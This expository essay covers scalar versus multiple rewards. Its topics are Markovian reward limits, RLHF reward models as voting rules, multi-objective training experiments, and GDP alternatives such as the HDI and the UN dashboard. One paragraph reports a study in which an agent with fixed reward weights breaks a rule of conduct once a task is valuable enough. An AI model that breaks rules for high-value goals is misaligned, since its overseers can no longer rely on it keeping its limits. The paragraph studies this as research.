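Most reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are *Markovian*, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that one scalar Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards.

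The theorem is an analogue of Harsanyi's and holds for a similar reason. A policy determines how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The expected total of a Markovian reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the frequencies. If a scalar reward reproduces the rule's ranking, two policies with the same expected total on every component must have the same scalar total. The scalar total therefore depends only on the component totals. These are also linear in the frequencies, and a linear function that depends only on other linear functions is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

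Skalse and Abate note that their result does not simply follow from Harsanyi's theorem, which covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. An agent may face infinitely many possible histories, and it can produce only the lotteries that some policy leads to. The weights in their result may also be negative, because it doesn't require the rule to respect Pareto dominance.

In the main example, no scalar reward can reproduce the max-min rule, which ranks policies by the lower of the two stakeholders' expected totals. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C gives each stakeholder an expected 5, so the rule ranks it above always choosing A or always choosing C, which both leave one stakeholder with 0. But any scalar reward gives the coin toss the average of its scores for A and C, and an average can't be higher than both.

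Other common rules also fail except in special cases:

| Rule | When one scalar Markovian reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the first reward and use the next only to break ties | All the rewards that policies can affect rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Maximise the lowest expected total | One reward's total is never above any other's, whatever the policy |
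| Meet as many thresholds as possible | The choice of policy never affects whether a threshold is met |
| Bring the first reward up to a threshold, then maximise the second | Both rewards rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

For the first rule, the obstacle is usually Debreu's (claim 2), because no scalar measure represents the ranking. The max-min ranking has a scalar measure, the lowest expected total, but that measure isn't the expected sum of any reward the agent could receive step by step.

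Skalse and Abate themselves supply a good reply for Silver and colleagues. If a designer cares only about which policy ranks first, then for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. In practice, a designer may also have to know the right trade-offs in advance to write down the reward that produces them.

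Conflicting discount rates create a further problem, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses. Like the planner whose two stakeholders discounted at different rates, an agent with such objectives can keep to its original plan only if the weights on those objectives change over time. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect these changes, so the designer has to let it depend on the past or add a clock to the state.

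Fixed weights can also fail when the stakes rise. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the task has any positive weight, the agent will almost certainly break the rule once the task is valuable enough, even where people never reward this. For example, a penalty of 100 points deters rule-breaking only for tasks worth less than 100. A strict prohibition avoids the problem, but it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be mistaken. The evidence comes from theory and experiments with small neural networks, and deployed language models may behave differently.

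### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this method, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that it treats conflicting choices as noise around a shared opinion. If people really disagree, the reward model is in effect a voting rule.

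Let P be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and let d be the difference between the responses' scores, r(y) − r(z). The standard *Bradley–Terry model* predicts that P is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when y's score is 1 higher. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty across pairs, where each pair's penalty is −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)).

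The rest of the derivation has three steps:

1. If d rises slightly, the penalty for the pair changes at the rate σ(d) − P, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the best scores, a slight change in r(y) can't reduce the average penalty. The differences between predicted and actual shares must therefore cancel out over all the responses that y is compared with, so y's average predicted share equals its average actual share.
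3. The average actual share is y's Borda score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average predicted share rises with r(y), by the same formula for every response if we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. The response with the higher Borda score therefore gets the higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo had found the equation in step 2 by 1929, in work on tournaments. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

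Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y has the highest Borda score, which here is the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. Y scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to X and 100% prefer it to Z. X scores 0.6, because 60% prefer it to each alternative, and Z scores 0.2. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards also rank Y first, at about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z.

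| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Y against X | 40% | 58% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |

The model gets the first comparison backwards because it has to fit all three comparisons with one number per response. If Z is removed, only the comparison between X and Y is left, and X gets the higher reward. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the winner depends on whether Z is included, even though everyone considers Z worse than Y.

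Y is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scoring favours such compromises. Critics object that it can also favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The way the data is prepared can also change the choice from Y to X. Before training, many developers replace each set of votes with the majority's verdict. Training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and X comes first with two.

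The next stage of training can greatly magnify a small difference in reward. The standard method multiplies the language model's original probability for each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly the developer weights reward. With β at 1, Y's lead of 0.31 multiplies its probability relative to X by about 1.4. With β at 10, the factor is about 21.

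### Duplicate answers and unanimous verdicts

Language models often produce the same answer in different words. Suppose we add three rewordings of X to the list, and people are indifferent between the four versions. If each tie counts as half a win, X now scores 0.54 and Y scores 0.52, so X comes first. Developers usually sample the responses from a model, so the number of rewordings may reflect what the model tends to produce more than anyone's preferences.

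Procaccia and others, as Halpern and colleagues report, proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training has this weakness and proposed a correction. The correction weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If the four versions of X together represent a third of the space, and Y and Z a third each, Y comes first again. Someone must still choose how to measure the distance between two responses, and different measures can give different weights.

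A more surprising failure arises because a real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and others studied models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. They proved that training can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second, because the weights that fit most of the comparisons best may get this pair wrong. If each response's score could be set independently, Bradley–Terry training would never make this mistake, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score.

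### What comparisons leave out

Whether X or Y is better depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't measure. The table gives two sets of welfare numbers between 0 and 1, both consistent with the rankings in the example.

| | Majority (60%): X, Y, Z | Minority (40%): X, Y, Z | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

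Choosing X loses about a third of the available welfare in case 1, and choosing Y loses about half in case 2. Social choice theorists measure this risk by *distortion*. To find a method's distortion, they divide the best average welfare available by the average welfare the method achieves, and take the highest value this ratio reaches across all the welfare numbers that fit the data.

Gölz and others calculated bounds on distortion when each person's choices are partly random. In their model, η measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. At η = 0 they choose at random, and when η is very large even a slight preference decides nearly every comparison. A high η makes welfare harder to maximise, because strong and weak preferences then produce the same answers. For large η, the worst-case ratio for Bradley–Terry training with no limit on optimisation is at least about η and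 at most some multiple of η². If each person contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can help, because a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed, and a developer could then maximise other formulas, such as the Nash product. The time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

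### Methods that keep the disagreement

A developer can also work from the pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores. A *maximal lottery* assigns each response a probability of being chosen. If we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the example, the maximal lottery always selects X, because a majority prefers X to each rival, so adding or removing Z makes no difference. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives each option a probability of one third.

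*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to a whole language model. The developer trains the model against copies of itself, rewarding it for responses that people are predicted to prefer to the opponent's. A policy is scored only against another policy, never on its own. Gölz and others proved that the method's distortion is at most about η/2 when η is large, which is the best possible guarantee for this kind of data.

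That guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't make X the right choice in case 1, where Y is far better for the minority and almost as good for the majority. The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates. Exact copies have no effect on a maximal lottery, but near-copies can change it, however similar they are to the original.

A developer can also train several reward models and keep them all. Two are enough here, one for each ranking. If the system follows the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, people get X and Y in proportion to their support. This works like a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to such a system.

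Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an outcome. The average effects that a system can have then form a convex set, and each person's welfare is linear in those effects. Developers can therefore estimate each person's preferences separately, maximise a weighted sum of welfare, and limit how much any person or group may lose. They can also maximise the welfare of the worst-off person. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to support the weighted sum, but developers still have to choose the weights and the limits.

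### Experiments with several rewards

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called LEMUR on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, running, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Two teachers with conflicting aims, such as speed and saving energy, compared short clips of the agent's behaviour. LEMUR learned a reward model for each teacher and trained six policies on different weighted sums of the two rewards. The main single-reward baselines either pooled all the comparisons into one reward model or averaged the two learned rewards, then trained one policy.

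Over five runs per task, both scalar baselines made almost no progress, while LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. However, Adikari and colleagues scored LEMUR for each teacher using whichever of its six policies suited that teacher best, while each baseline had only one policy. By this measure, two policies producing A and C would score 10 for both stakeholders, although only one stakeholder can get that score at a time. The comparison is fair if each user can pick their own policy, but it doesn't show that LEMUR finds a better compromise when everyone has to share one. Each of the six policies still maximises a weighted sum.

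PbMORL, an earlier method that also learns a vector reward and trains six policies, is a closer comparison. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on one task, at 3.67 million against 2.27 million, but the difference on the other three was within the variation between runs. Programs acted as the teachers in these tests. In a small additional trial, Adikari and colleagues were the teachers, and their 200 comparisons for each of two aims were enough to produce visibly different ways of running.

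Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared nine existing ways of combining the three objectives, including a weighted sum and a version of Chebyshev scalarisation, with one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs on models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. One model reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives. This drop depended heavily on the model, and on a newer one only the weighted sum caused it.

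In their explanation, a small training step improves an objective if responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores. If short, clear answers score well but are more often wrong, training can raise the combined score while accuracy falls. The explanation is incomplete because it covers only one step at a time and did not reveal the drop in accuracy on these problems.

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its link with the combined score becomes too weak. In the best setting, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. COVER brought no gain on an easier set, where the weighted sum already worked well. The gain also came partly from a change in priorities. Accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight, and the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so a developer who cares enough about short answers might still prefer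 the original weights. All ten methods in the experiment merge the objectives into one score or one training update, so it doesn't test whether keeping them separate is better.

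## Measuring a society's progress with an index or a dashboard

Governments also have to choose between one score and several when they publish statistics on how a country is doing. The usual main figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. GDP is a sum weighted by market prices. If a haircut costs five times as much as a loaf of bread, it counts five times as much, and nobody has to decide how much either one matters.

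GDP's drawback is that it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it and leaves out most things without a price, such as unpaid care. It also doesn't fall when a country uses up its forests. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*).

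In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says that governments still rely on GDP because people find a single number easy to grasp, laws and financial rules depend on GDP, the alternatives are fragmented, and politicians have little incentive to switch. GDP figures also come out every quarter, while several of the indicators the group proposes using alongside GDP are two to four years out of date when they appear.

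### The Human Development Index

The best-known alternative is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched in 1990. It combines health, education and income after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2010 edition, a life expectancy of 20 years scored 0 and 83.2 years scored 1, so a country at 47 years scored 27/63.2, or 0.43. For income, UNDP takes the logarithm first, so each doubling adds the same amount to the score. The 2010 income scale ran from $163 to $108,211 a year.

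Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This changed p, the inequality parameter described earlier, from 1 to 0. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers the switch arguably the most significant innovation in that year's report. A country scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean, 0.6, as a country scoring 0.6 on all three, but its geometric mean is only 0.55.

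The HDI penalises uneven scores across its three dimensions but not inequality between people, because each score is based on a national average. If one family took half of a country's income, the HDI would stay the same.

### The price of a year of life

Both formulas imply an exchange rate between income and life expectancy. With the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life expectancy adds 1/63.2 to the health score, and an extra dollar of income per person adds about 1/(6.5y) to the income score, where y is income per person and 6.5 is the natural logarithm of 108,211/163. The extra year is therefore worth 6.5y/63.2, or about 10% of income per person, in every country.

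The change in a geometric mean depends on the percentage by which each score rises. An extra year of life expectancy, L, raises the health score by a fraction 1/(L − 20), and an extra dollar of income per person, y, raises the income score by a fraction 1/(y × ln(y/163)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the value of a year in dollars, y × ln(y/163)/(L − 20).

| | Zimbabwe | Qatar |
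|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $176 | $79,426 |
| Life expectancy | 47 | 76 |
| Value of an extra year, arithmetic mean | $18 | $8,200 |
| Value of an extra year, geometric mean | $0.51 | $8,800 |

The economist Martin Ravallion calculated the figures in the last row, which appear in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* and NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010). The row above applies the old formula to the 2010 scales. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Under the formulas above, the switch lowers this value wherever the income score is lower than the health score.

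Zimbabwe's figure is low because its income was only just above the bottom of the scale. An extra 52 cents raised its income score by 3.8%, enough to offset the loss of a year of life. If UNDP had put the bottom of the scale at $100, a year would have been worth $3.69 in Zimbabwe, seven times as much, while Qatar's figure would have risen by only 8%. Because the index multiplies its scores, the value it gives a year of life depends on where each scale's zero is, and that choice accounted for most of the figure for Zimbabwe, the poorest country.

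These amounts are per year, so 51 cents comes to about $24 over a 47-year life, still far less than people seem to think a year of life is worth. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* cites an estimate that people value preventing one death at 120 to 180 times their country's income per person. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, each year is worth three to four and a half years' income, or roughly $530 to $790 in Zimbabwe. The arithmetic mean gives about $850 on the same basis, much closer to that range.

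In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion adds that the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

### Whether the HDI needs sensible trade-offs

*What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (NYU DRI, 2010) contains a defence of the new formula on the grounds that the HDI measures people's capabilities and is neither a utility function nor a social welfare function, so its exchange rates imply nothing about the value of a life. The defence also includes a criticism of the old formula, which gave an improvement in one dimension the same value whatever level had already been reached.

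Ravallion replied, correctly, that this second point is itself a complaint about exchange rates. Every composite index has them, and a government that set out to raise its HDI would have to act on them. The defence works better for people who only want to compare countries, because the two formulas rank countries almost identically. People in high-income countries mostly have long lives and good schools too, so the weights seldom affect the ranking. Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity and to its message that development is more than economic growth, and neither depends on the value the index places on an extra year of life in Zimbabwe.

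Sensible trade-offs and sensible rankings can conflict. Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with one of a family of indices developed by Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that those indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

Anand objects to the new formula, arguing that an extra year of life should have the same value in rich and poor countries. The old formula met this requirement in one sense, since a year added the same number of points everywhere, but in dollars it made a year in Qatar worth about 450 times as much as one in Zimbabwe. That ratio reflects how little an extra dollar adds to Qatar's score and doesn't necessarily mean that a Qatari's life matters more.

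### The United Nations dashboard

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked the Secretary-General for expert advice on a limited number of "country-owned" and universally applicable indicators to complement GDP. He appointed an expert group in May 2025, and its co-chairs, Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu (of Basu and Mitra's theorem on infinite streams), presented its report in May 2026. The group recommends a *dashboard*, a table of indicators that stay separate, with 31 entries in four components.

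| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, wealth share of the richest 1%, overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stocks of produced and natural capital, trust in other people |

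Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect the data.

The group acknowledges that when some indicators improve and others worsen, a dashboard can't clearly show whether a country is better off overall. This is the limitation of Pareto dominance, and it gets worse as indicators are added. If the 31 indicators moved independently and each was as likely to improve as to worsen, all of them would move in the same direction in about one year in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes this more likely, but a year in which all 31 improve would still be rare.

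The group therefore also wants a few headline numbers, and describes two possibilities. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality, raising it for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for less equal ones. The group leaves the exact formula open. One option is to multiply income by (1 − G)/(1 − G*), where G is the country's Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, and G* is the reference level. With G* at 0.35, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.45 scores about $16,900. A country with an income of $18,000 and a Gini index of 0.30 scores higher, at about $19,400.

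The broader indicator also subtracts an amount for each non-monetary dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which a country falls short of a benchmark. For example, if each missing year of life expectancy counts as a 3% loss of income (an invented rate) and the first country is five years short, its score falls from $16,900 to about $14,500. Researchers have estimated such rates for life expectancy, but the group notes that nobody has yet done so for some of the other dimensions.

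The members could not agree on either indicator or any other. They suggest that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to continue the work. Their disagreement illustrates claim 1, because they accept that a coherent headline number would be useful and that different assumptions can produce very different numbers.

### Where the weights come from

The group divides methods for weighting an index's dimensions into those that derive the weights from patterns in the data and those that start from a value judgement. The last three rows of the table list methods of the second kind.

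| Method | Source of the weights | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Statistical patterns, such as which indicators move together | The value judgements remain hidden |
| Fixed in advance | A convention, usually equal weights | The trade-offs are arbitrary |
| Deliberation | Experts, policymakers or public consultations | Results depend on the framing and on who takes part |
| Preferences | People's choices, their stated priorities or their life satisfaction | Preferences are hard to measure |

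Data-driven methods can summarise a large table, but they don't show what matters. Principal components analysis, a common method, gives the most weight to indicators that vary together. It might give loneliness a small weight because loneliness is only weakly related to income or schooling, although that weak relationship is a reason to report it.

The effect of equal weights depends on the scales, so they are less neutral than they look. Under the HDI's old formula, raising the top of the health scale from 83.2 years to 100 would have made each year of life count 21% less. With the geometric mean, the top of the scale no longer affects the ranking, but the bottom does, as Zimbabwe's case shows.

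Preference-based weights are easier to defend because people can check what they mean. If a survey finds that an extra year of healthy life goes with the same rise in life satisfaction as 20% more income, an index can value that year at 20% of income. But if people adapt to poor health and report the same satisfaction as before, this method will give health too little weight.

### What governments have done since May 2026

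The expert group asked governments to set up national dashboards by 2027 and the UN to publish an annual global report from that year. Member states broadly welcomed the proposals in May but raised concerns about missing data and the cost of collecting it. According to the United Nations (2026), Spain, one of the two countries leading the negotiations, then invited written contributions and received more than 160. A paper based on them went to member states on 4 September. It reports that contributors remain divided, with some wanting no headline number, others a few, and others a single composite index.

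The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, which had taken over from Guyana. The two countries have published a plan that begins with thematic discussions and leads towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution, so governments have not yet decided whether there will be a headline number.

Some countries have started work without waiting for a resolution. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. Britain tracks 59 indicators of its own through the Treasury's guidance on judging policies, and has changed them since the pandemic to focus more on inequality. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports that Indonesia, Trinidad and Tobago, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia are taking part in a project to prepare national road maps.

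Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the published reactions to the report and found the same division. Some writers think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP.

### Fleurbaey's case for several indicators

Fleurbaey, who advised the expert group on headline indicators, had argued a few months earlier in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that the choice between an index and a dashboard is a false one. He reasons that a decision-maker who uses a dashboard consistently must be ranking combinations of its entries, and that a numerical function can represent this ranking. Publishing only a dashboard therefore leaves decision-makers to construct the number themselves. But a number alone is of little use either, because people need the dashboard to see why the number fell.

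Second, he argues that the indicator should come before the dashboard. Statisticians who begin with a list of domains have no theory of how to combine them and fall back on conventions such as equal weights. He recommends starting with a measure of how well each person's life is going and a formula for combining these measures across people. Statisticians can then break the formula into parts, such as the average and the loss from inequality, which make up the dashboard.

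This order also captures overlapping hardships, which national averages miss. Suppose half of a country's people are in poor health and half have no schooling. The averages are the same whether or not these are the same people, but it is worse if they are and hardships compound each other. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, propose wider use of multidimensional poverty indices, which count the deprivations each person suffers at once. The UN dashboard includes one such index.

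Fleurbaey's third point is that a pluralist society can't agree on one indicator, because people disagree about how to compare lives and how much priority to give the worst off. He proposes that statisticians publish an indicator, with its own dashboard, for every reasonable school of thought. He excludes views that are inconsistent or that rest on principles such as racism. He names four main schools, and an invented society of four people shows how the schools' indicators can differ. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the first year and then the second.

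| Person | Parents | Income before tax | Income after tax and benefits | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Poor | 10, 10 | 30, 20 | 6, 4 |
| Ben | Poor | 50, 70 | 45, 65 | 7, 8 |
| Cleo | Rich | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 6, 6 |
| Dan | Rich | 90, 90 | 75, 85 | 8, 8 |

Between the two years, Ben earns more, and the government cuts both taxes and Ann's benefits. The indicators below are simple versions of those Fleurbaey suggests.

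| School | Indicator | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Lowest income after tax and benefits | 30 | 20 |
| Libertarianism | Lowest ratio of income after tax to income before tax | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Meritocracy | Average income of the group with the poorer background | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Utilitarianism | Average life satisfaction | 6.75 | 6.5 |

Total income rises from 180 to 200, so the second year scores higher on a measure like GDP. It also scores higher on the libertarian and meritocratic indicators, while the first year scores higher on the egalitarian and utilitarian ones. By the libertarian measure, Dan is the worst off in the first year because he keeps the smallest share of what he earns.

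Publishing all four indicators shows the ethical disagreement, which is more informative than combining them into a composite. But the four scores are themselves a short dashboard, and neither year scores better on all of them. A government can also quote whichever indicator went up, and somebody has to decide which schools of thought are reasonable. Fleurbaey admits that including libertarianism is debatable, since many libertarians judge policies by rights instead of results.

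### Whether consistent decisions need a number

The first step of Fleurbaey's argument is sound for anyone who can rank every pair of options on a finite list. However, a decision-maker who can't rank every pair can still be consistent, for example by never accepting an option worse than one already refused. Even a complete ranking may be impossible to represent with a single number for each option if environmental limits take absolute priority and outcomes vary continuously (claim 2).

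Decisions also reveal only part of an aggregation formula. Suppose a government adopts a clean-air rule that adds half a year to life expectancy and costs 2% of income, and rejects another that adds the same and costs 5%. If the exchange rate is constant, these decisions imply that a year is worth between 4% and 10% of income. The government doesn't need to choose a rate within that range until a decision depends on it. Users of a dashboard therefore have to do only as much of the aggregation as their decisions require.

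Fleurbaey's argument is stronger for a government that makes many decisions in different ministries. If the transport ministry spends up to 4% of income to save a year of life and the health ministry spends up to 10%, the government could save more years at the same cost by moving money from health to transport until the two rates are closer. This assumes that the transport ministry is turning down projects that cost only slightly more than 4%. Unlike a dashboard with 31 entries, an agreed exchange rate, or even an agreed range, would expose the problem. But a parliament's votes can form cycles, so it may have no consistent ranking for a number to represent.

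### Damage that income can't replace

Dashboards are useful for finding out where a country is doing badly and what might help. The expert group objects to relying on a single total mainly because it can produce a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of wealth hides the loss of nature. If produced capital rises from 100 to 170 while natural capital falls from 100 to 50, the total rises from 200 to 220. The country then appears to be on a sustainable path although it has lost half its natural capital.

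This is a good objection to sums, but some other formulas avoid it. The geometric mean falls from 100 to 92 in this example, although it would rise to 112 if produced capital reached 250. The minimum falls to 50 however much produced capital grows. A formula could also give no credit for growth while a country exceeds an environmental limit. The objection counts against unlimited substitution, which a scalar measure need not allow.

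A separate table for the environment still has advantages, because nobody knows the right price for a species or a stable climate, and a wrong price in a total is harder to notice than a falling line on a chart. Bizikova notes that many aspects of well-being and sustainability have no monetary value, so it is difficult to add them up the way GDP does. Some losses don't fit in a dashboard either. The expert group thinks that torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics and calls for qualitative monitoring alongside the numbers.

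People may ignore long dashboards. The United Nations University (UNU) considers headline indices critically important because the existing alternatives to GDP are so fragmented that they often fail to guide decisions.

### Comparisons that hold for many weights

Statisticians can draw more conclusions than a dashboard supports, even without choosing exact weights for an index. They can apply the test from Sen's partial comparability to the weights, and rank one country above another only if it scores higher under every acceptable set.

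Suppose three countries have scores for health, education and income, and each dimension must get at least a quarter of the total weight. As with exchange rates, we only have to check the extremes, which are the three cases where one dimension gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each.

| Country | Health, education, income | Half on health | Half on education | Half on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
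| K | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| L | 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| M | 0.60, 0.70, 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

K scores higher than L in all three cases, and therefore at every acceptable set of weights, even though L has better education and so isn't dominated. K and M remain unranked, but a statistical office could still report that K is ahead unless income gets more than 1.67 times the weight of health. Readers could then judge whether their own priorities are near that point. With equal weights the order is K, M, L, but a published league table would not show that K's lead over M is much less secure than its lead over L.

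The same approach works for inequality. Fleurbaey recommends calculating the egalitarian indicator for a range of values of ρ, the strength of aversion to inequality. His formula is the power mean with p equal to 1 − ρ. In the society of four people, it gives these scores for income after tax and benefits:

| ρ | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 42.7 |
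| 2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

The second year scores better if ρ is below about 1.2 and worse if it is higher. Other comparisons hold for every ρ from 0 upwards. To find them, we add up incomes one at a time, from poorest to richest. If one distribution's running total is never lower than the other's and is sometimes higher, it scores at least as well at every such ρ. For example, incomes of 31, 35, 43 and 80 beat the first year's 30, 30, 45 and 75, even though the third person has less. The running totals are 31, 66, 109 and 189 against 30, 60, 105 and 180.

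Someone still has to choose the range of acceptable weights, and a wide range leaves many pairs unranked. Even a ranking that holds for every set of weights in that range may change with a different formula, set of scales or list of indicators. Within those limits, a statistical office can tell readers which comparisons depend on the weights without asking them to accept any one set.
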